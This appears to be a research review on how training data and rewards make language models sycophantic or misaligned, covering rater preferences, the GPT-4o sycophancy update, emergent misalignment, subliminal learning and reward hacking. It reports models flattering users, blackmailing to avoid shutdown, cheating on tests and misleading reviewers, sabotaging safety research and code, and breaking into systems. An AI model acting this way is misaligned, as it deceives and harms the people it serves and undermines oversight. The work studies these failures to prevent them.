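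A system prompt asking two of the original models to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect, so an operator can cause some of the same damage without training the model further.

The researchers say only that warmth and accuracy may not be independent by default. The experiment does not show that every warm model must be less accurate, because its training set was not designed to teach the chatbot to be kind to a sad user and still correct them. A developer could write examples that teach both.

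### How a small preference becomes a large one

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user instead of giving accurate answers or good advice. Training on preference data can make models more sycophantic, because raters sometimes choose the answer they like over the one that is right.

The reward model that stands in for raters gives each answer a score, r. The standard formula is

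P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted preference is 50%. If 60% of raters prefer an agreeable but wrong answer to a correct one that contradicts the user, the reward model fits this best when the logistic function σ of the score gap is 0.6. The gap is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of the wrong answer.

The chatbot's training then pursues that gap. Developers typically reward high scores but penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point. A number called β sets the strength of the penalty. With only two possible answers, the best the model can do is

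new odds of the wrong answer = old odds × e^(gap / β)

Suppose the model originally gave the wrong answer 20% of the time, which is odds of 0.25.

| Strength of penalty (β) | Wrong answers if 60% of raters prefer them | Wrong answers if 40% prefer them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 0.4% |

Direct preference optimisation, which pursues the same goal without a separate reward model, commonly uses a β of 0.1. At that setting, if a modest majority of raters prefers an occasional mistake, training makes it the model's normal answer. If the same majority rejects the mistake, training almost eliminates it. Real training rarely reaches this idealised result, and scores also depend on clarity, length and many other features. Still, the example shows why a slight preference for agreement in the data could matter.

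### How much raters favour agreement

Researchers at Anthropic made an influential early case against preference data in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). They tested five assistants, which often backed down from a correct answer when the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

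To look for a cause, they had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data by 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful or well written. They fitted a statistical model that predicted raters' choices from these features with 71% accuracy. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors, though no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

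Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model for Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It usually scored a well-explained correction higher than a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. On the hardest misconceptions, however, the persuasive answer scored higher 45% of the time. Training on those scores would push the chatbot towards the wrong answer in those cases.

Some kinds of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning. But the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so the researchers thought earlier stages had probably contributed too.

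Later studies found that raters' preferences depend on who the raters are and what they are judging. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language than the rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) distinguished warranted from unwarranted agreement with a user's claim. They scored how agreeable the answers were in three datasets. The gap below is the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

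| Dataset | Who chose | Overall gap | Gap when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowd workers playing the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a comparison site | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Excluding the many comparisons in which both answers were equally agreeable, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets, close to the 60% in the worked example. But much of that agreement was appropriate, because the user was right. The last column is more worrying, because visitors to Chatbot Arena clearly preferred answers that endorsed their bad moral claims. Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred answers that did not. The datasets differ in both questions and raters,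 so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested models as judges, but did not train models on these datasets. They had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 desirable values, such as empathy and social harmony. The prompt never mentioned sycophancy, yet the instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After training on such instructions, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the instructions rewarded the opposite values. The researchers had picked values likely to cause trouble, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Still, a developer could build flattery into a reward without using human raters.

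### Which training stage makes models sycophantic

Yang and colleagues tested versions of three open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, saved after each stage of training. The table shows the three models' average score on each test.

| Test | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when challenged | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
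| Takes the user's side on matters of opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flatters or validates when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Fine-tuning had a much larger effect on advice. One of the biggest later increases was in Olmo 3, whose sycophancy score on opinions rose from 82% to 94% during the last stage, in which programs check the model's answers. That stage does not depend on raters' tastes, so it is not obvious why sycophancy rose.

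The title *Don't Blame The Preferences* probably overstates the finding a little. Many fine-tuning examples are conversations with earlier chatbots, including ChatGPT, that OpenAI had already trained on people's preferences. Raters could therefore influence a new model through ordinary-looking fine-tuning data. The base models' scores are also less reliable, because those models often produced incoherent text that the researchers had to discard. Still, the results are good evidence that changing only the preference data would leave much of the problem in these models.

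### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update mentioned earlier is the best-known example of a product becoming too agreeable. OpenAI began releasing it on 24 April 2025 and soon found that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. On 27 April the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

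OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thought this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused "too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users before the full release, and they seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The trial, much like the thumbs-up button, measured whether people liked the answers, so it could hardly reveal that they liked them for bad reasons.

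This is a developer's early assessment of its own mistake, and it does not give figures for how much each change contributed. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for delaying its release.

### What flattery does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether people discount flattery, in which case it might be harmless. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done, and found that the models did so 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers had been judged by readers to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time on average.

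They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of these disputes and read either a flattering or a more critical reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right, after flattery | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
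| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |

Participants nevertheless trusted the flattering chatbot more, and in two of the experiments they rated its answers 9% higher for quality (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint). A developer that trained on those ratings would be rewarding advice that made people less willing to apologise.

Two other results concern anthropomorphism. Replies in a warm, human-like style changed people's judgements no more than neutral replies with the same content. Whether participants thought a person or an AI had written the reply also made no significant difference. A label saying "this is an AI" may therefore do little to protect people from bad advice. The 2022 classification concentrated on how human a chatbot seems, but the harm here came from the chatbot agreeing with users.

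Cheng and colleagues asked people right after one session what they intended to do, and did not check whether they later apologised. The "dependence" in their title refers to people saying they would use the chatbot again. The researchers designed one chatbot to flatter and another to criticise, so the experiments do not measure the effect of any particular commercial chatbot, although the flattering one endorsed users about as often as leading products did.

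### Memory, persona and repeated pressure

A product can change how much a model flatters its users after training is complete. Many chatbots now remember facts about a user and add them to the model's instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with 3,298 messages from invented users, each containing a claim whose validity they had assessed beforehand. They gave 14 models, some released in early 2026, a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message. Inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average, but a profile of the wrong person had little effect.

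Without a profile, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48% across models. Adding a profile raised the rate by 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Some developers had evidently made much more progress than others, and all of them have since released newer models.

Placing a long series of technical questions between the profile and the message reduced the profile's effect. A long conversation full of personal details slightly increased agreement, even when it came from a different user. The profiles were synthetic and closely related to the claims, whereas a real product's memory contains many irrelevant facts, so these figures may not hold for ordinary use.

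*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three models on questions they could answer correctly, and found that they agreed with a user's wrong opinion more often when the user repeated it over several rounds than when the user stated it once.

The user's behavior also affects how often models agree inappropriately. In the Meta tests without profiles, the models did so with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% from users who invited it. Models may therefore be least likely to correct people who are sure of a false belief. Together with the results on sadness, this suggests that tests with calm, neutral questions will underestimate the risk to people who are upset or convinced of something untrue.

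A chatbot's persona can reinforce stereotypes. Weidinger and colleagues cited a study of five commercial voice assistants in South Korea that all had female voices and described themselves as beautiful. Another product offered a White assistant called Jake, a Black one called Darnell and a Hispanic one called Antonio. Companies can reverse these design choices. In 2021 Apple stopped giving Siri a female voice by default in English, and in 2024 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT voice after the actor Scarlett Johansson objected that it sounded like hers.

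Users can bring their own gender stereotypes to a chatbot even when it has no voice. Jared Wong and Jin Kim found in 2023 that people were more likely to think of ChatGPT as male than female, but that this reversed when the researchers emphasised its ability to give emotional support.

### Emotional dependence

The most informative trial of long-term use came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in 2025. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and one type of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended). Participants answered questions about loneliness, time spent with other people and emotional dependence on the chatbot before and after the four weeks.

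People who spoke with a chatbot seemed at first to be less lonely and less dependent on it than people who typed, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. People who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who had open-ended ones.

People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less. But they chose how long to use it, and lonely people may choose to use it more. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 users are lonely and that the chatbot affects nobody's loneliness. If half of the lonely users and a tenth of the rest become heavy users, 56% of the 180 heavy users will be lonely, compared with 12% of the light users. Fang and colleagues could rule out this explanation for voice, which they assigned at random, but not for time spent. They also had no group that went without a chatbot.

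Serious attachment appears to affect a small share of users. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be about 1.2 million people. OpenAI used its own detection method and warned that such conversations are hard to count because they are rare.

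Users' attachment to chatbots became visible when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. So many users complained of losing a model they were fond of that the company restored it for paying customers within days. It is hard to say how much of the reaction was dependence and how much was ordinary preference for a familiar product.

### Children and teenagers

Most of the evidence on minors comes from surveys and incidents, because researchers can't ethically assign children to months of conversation with a flattering AI companion. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, surveyed 1,060 teenagers in 2025 and found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once.

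*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed or could have harmed someone under 18. Two people coded each incident for the type of harm and the failure most directly responsible. They coded overreliance or misleading human-like design as the main failure in 146 incidents (11%), 49 of which involved psychological harm to a child. Sexualised images and other misuse were more common.

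One of the 146 is the suicide of a 14-year-old American boy in 2024. He had talked for months with a persona on Character.AI, a service that lets users chat with invented characters. Jiao and colleagues note that the product did not direct him to help when he mentioned self-harm, and that it offered a minor an emotionally intimate relationship. In November 2025, Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters.

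The study covers many kinds of AI, including recommendation systems and image generators, so 11% is not a rate for chatbots. Like other incident counts, it also misses harms that nobody reports. For example, a child's gradual withdrawal from friends leaves no public record, unlike a death that leads to a lawsuit. Before the coders discussed their disagreements, their agreement on the main failure was 0.67 on a scale similar to kappa, so the researchers treat those results as provisional. They record which failures and harms occurred together but do not claim that one caused the other.

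### Why testing the model is not enough

A tester can show that a model says "I love you" or endorses a false belief, and can often trace the behaviour to a stage of training. This behaviour is a hazard in the terms used earlier, and whether it becomes a harm depends on what a person then believes or does. Weidinger and colleagues argued in 2022 that researchers would therefore have to study the user and the model together.

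Most tests also score one answer at a time. Jiao and colleagues point out that a companion app could pass every such test and still make a child dependent on it over several weeks. In 2025 Lujain Ibrahim, Canfer Akbulut and colleagues had a simulated user hold longer conversations with four leading models. Most of the human-like behaviours they looked for, such as claiming feelings or building a relationship, appeared only after several turns.

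A model may behave differently in a test than in the product people use. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found different levels of sycophancy in answers from chat websites and answers from the programming interfaces that researchers normally use. The comparison used 1,000 Reddit posts whose writers were in the wrong and 1,000 disputes told from both sides. The instructions, memory and filters that the websites add may explain the difference.

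A trial of the whole product could avoid these problems. A company might turn memory off for a random group of adults and, with their consent, ask several months later about their friendships, their decisions and how easily they could do without the chatbot. Companies already routinely test updates on random groups of users, so they have the means to run such trials. OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update this way, but it recorded ratings, preferences and usage, which can all improve as a chatbot becomes more flattering.

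## Misaligned behaviour learned from data

A chatbot learns to flatter its users when its training rewards flattery, even if its developer wanted something else. Misalignment also includes more serious conflicts with what the developer wants, such as a model sabotaging the software it is supposed to write. The DeepMind taxonomies have no risk area for misalignment, while Slattery and colleagues put it in their AI system safety domain.

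Researchers have studied the role of training data by changing it and then testing the model on different tasks. In several of these experiments, the model learned bad behaviour that was nothing like the text that produced it.

### From insecure code to bank robbery

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and argued for enslaving humans. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was strongest in GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational, so the flaws alone were not enough to cause it.

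Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and got the same effect from wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and mathematics. When asked for quick ways to make money, a GPT-4o model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice, which reviewers are more likely to miss, had a slightly larger effect than absurd advice.

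Wang and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but in the coding data it appeared only when 75% of the examples were insecure. Further training on fewer than 200 examples of secure code almost eliminated the broad misbehaviour. They caution that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to reverse.

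### Villains in the pretraining text

During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including villains. This may explain why a model fine-tuned on insecure code can also give malicious advice on other subjects. When fine-tuning favours insecure code, the model can lower its loss by imitating a character who would write it. Someone who secretly sabotages a customer's software would probably give other malicious advice too.

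A simplified calculation shows how this might work. Suppose the model starts with odds of 1 to 999 that the assistant in a conversation is malicious. It expects a malicious assistant to write insecure code 50% of the time and an honest one 5% of the time. Each insecure example then multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.05, or 10, so after n examples

odds that the assistant is malicious = (1/999) × 10ⁿ

After three examples, the two characters are about equally likely. But if a teacher has asked for flawed code to show a class, both characters would supply it about equally often, so the ratio is about 1 and the odds stay the same. This fits the result for educational code. The numbers are only an illustration, because real fine-tuning adjusts parameters gradually and does not calculate odds.

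The OpenAI team looked for such characters inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate patterns called features. One feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports finding the relevant internal activity before any harmful fine-tuning, which makes it more plausible that this activity causes the misalignment.

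Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the kind of web page behind these features. They searched a million pages from an open training set, as a stand-in for the undisclosed data of four open models. The pages that activated the features most included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercion and abuse, and sarcastic opinion posts. The researchers then fine-tuned models on this material in different forms. These are the results for Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters:

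| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written bad medical advice | 35% | 5% |
| The web pages, tidied into questions and answers | at most 4.6% | 32% |
| New questions and answers that a model wrote from those pages | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| New questions and answers that a model wrote from random pages | 4.0% | similar |

The subject of the pages mattered, since random pages had less effect. But human-written text on the same subjects did not produce coherent misalignment. Vetter and colleagues could not tell whether this difference came from the form of the answers or from something about model-written phrasing. Each test used only 240 answers, with another model as the judge, so 10.4% is 25 answers. The team also lacked the computing power to test whether removing such pages from pretraining would eliminate emergent misalignment.

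### Traits passed on in lists of numbers

Later in 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that fine-tuning data can change a model's behaviour without mentioning it. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal.

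The researchers called this subliminal learning and found it in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. A misaligned teacher could pass on misalignment in the same way, though the student generally had to start from the same base model as the teacher.

The teacher's preference apparently makes some numbers slightly more likely, and a student that learns to match those numbers picks up the preference. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) cites work in which the effect vanished when researchers did not train on the points where teacher and student would have predicted different numbers.

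Nief and colleagues found the effect to be fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. In one test, the Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals before training. After training, the share was 50% with an add-on of the best size and 21% with the size Cloud and colleagues had used. When the researchers removed the system prompt that the model had seen during training, the share was only 13% even with the best add-on. Adjusting all the model's parameters eliminated the effect.

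The title may be an overstatement, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, and nobody outside the company can tell whether the results for its larger models also depend on LoRA. A business that adapts an existing model with a small add-on such as LoRA may have more reason to worry than a developer that retrains the whole model. Neither could find the problem by searching the numbers for harmful content.

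### What models read about AI

Pretraining text includes science fiction about murderous computers and research papers about AI systems that deceive their makers. Some researchers suspect that models learn from such text how an AI is supposed to behave, a possibility they call self-fulfilling misalignment. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice and colleagues tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI between models.

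One study tested each model on 4,174 situations with two possible actions. In one situation, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the model's own values instead of the developers' goals. For some of the situations, the researchers had generated documents about AIs facing similar choices, and these documents made up about 1% of the training text for two of the models.

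| Text about AI | Misaligned choices on questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless after identical fine-tuning and preference training, the model trained with good examples still chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of base-model training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout.

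Contrary to the theory, the model trained on extra stories about bad AIs behaved better after the later training than the model trained without them. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away, as in the experiment with 4chan text. The good examples also failed to protect models against emergent misalignment. Each training run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, so the team could not repeat the runs to measure chance variation.

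In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same documents on a stronger model, similar to the company's o4-mini. It compared a version trained on 230,000 documents about good AIs, one trained on as many about bad AIs, and one trained on neither. On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the good-AI version scored best and the bad-AI version worst, as expected, though the gaps were smaller. After reasoning training, the difference mostly disappeared on more realistic tests. In conversations, both the good-AI and bad-AI versions behaved at least as well as the one trained on neither, and on one benchmark the bad-AI version improved more than the good-AI version. When the models worked as agents, their scores did not differ significantly on average.

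OpenAI added the documents only after pretraining and left out safety training, so a different training procedure might have preserved the effect. But this is the closest test so far of whether the finding applies to commercial models, and the result was mostly negative.

### Teaching reasons instead of answers

Anthropic had better results with other kinds of text. It had found that Claude would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

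| Added training data | Amount | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

In the advice data, the user has the dilemma and the model only talks about it, so the examples look quite unlike the test. Yet this small dataset worked as well as one 28 times its size. The model trained on it also did best on a separate automated audit, whereas training on close copies of the test barely changed the audit results. The advice data's success depended heavily on the quality of the answers. Before training, Claude had rewritten each one to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes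 how the company wants Claude to behave, and without this step the rate was 19%.

In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories did not mention blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

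This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding. Anthropic's documents described in detail the character it wanted, and its later training reinforced that character, while OpenAI's later training covered mathematics, coding and reasoning. Anthropic has used these methods on its released models since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on these tests, but Anthropic also changed other parts of its training. Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence on how the methods work at different model sizes.

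### When cheating earns the reward

They also do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. Reinforcement learning can cause this without a single bad document. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming problem whose tests are wrong, so that no honest solution passes. One attempt makes the program quit before the tests run, and the checker counts this as a pass. A common method scores each attempt against the group:

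advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

The cheating attempt gets a reward of 1 and the honest attempts get 0, so the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The cheating attempt has an advantage of about 2.6, and each honest attempt has an advantage of about −0.4. Training therefore makes cheating more likely and honest work less likely.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, built 103 problems and used them to train Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, with hints about how to cheat. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also became more likely to blackmail people and to frame a colleague. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported similar results in 2025, including sabotage of safety research.

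Changing the instructions largely prevented the wider misbehaviour. When the prompt said during training that cheating was acceptable in this case, the model still cheated but otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. As with the educational code, the context seems to have changed what the model learned from the same act. Another team, which Jose and Stastny cite, found no measurable benefit from such prompts in the models it tested.

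Jose and Stastny then tried to convey the same message by training the model on about 56,000 invented articles and other texts that presented cheating as a useful way to find faults in tests. The model said it approved of cheating and defended this view in debates, so a developer who had only interviewed it would have thought the training had worked. But after the reinforcement learning, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents. The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened the link between cheating and bad behaviour that they were meant to break.

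Similar behaviour occurs outside these experiments. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that cheat on tasks and write reports convincing enough to mislead a reviewer. Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems during security tests, which the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) partly attributes to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* also lists case studies from July 2026 in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code and assisted fraud. Rewards for finishing tasks could plausibly produce such behaviour, but an incident alone cannot show which part of training caused it.

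### How far alignment training carries over

Developers would like good behaviour to spread as readily as bad behaviour does in these experiments. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The same company had reported the success with ethical advice seven months earlier, with weaker models.

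Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, are more optimistic. They had AI agents devise training methods for ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. However, all ten problems already had public tests, so the agents could measure their progress. Lindsey's concern applies most to situations nobody has thought to test.

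### Why a list of bad data is not enough

Many taxonomies pair a kind of data with the harm it resembles, such as toxic text with toxic output and private text with leaks. Under such a taxonomy, a company that fine-tunes a model on faulty car maintenance advice would have reason to check whether the model's answers about cars are safe, but no reason to test it on unrelated questions, such as how to make money quickly.

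The content of training data does not always show whether the data should be labelled harmful. Insecure code had different effects depending on the conversation around it, and lists of numbers could pass on a preference only to certain models. To predict the result, a developer needs to know the context of the examples, the model that will learn from them and the training method, none of which are recorded in a column headed "harmful data".

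Harm is also hard to attribute when two stages of training interact. Suppose a model gives malicious answers 20% of the time, but only because it was pretrained on text about villains and then fine-tuned on insecure code. Removing either set of data would reduce the rate to zero, so each appears to account for all of the harm, and the two shares add up to 200%. If the developer removed only the insecure code, the model would still know how villains talk, and another dataset or a badly designed reward might still lead it to give malicious answers.
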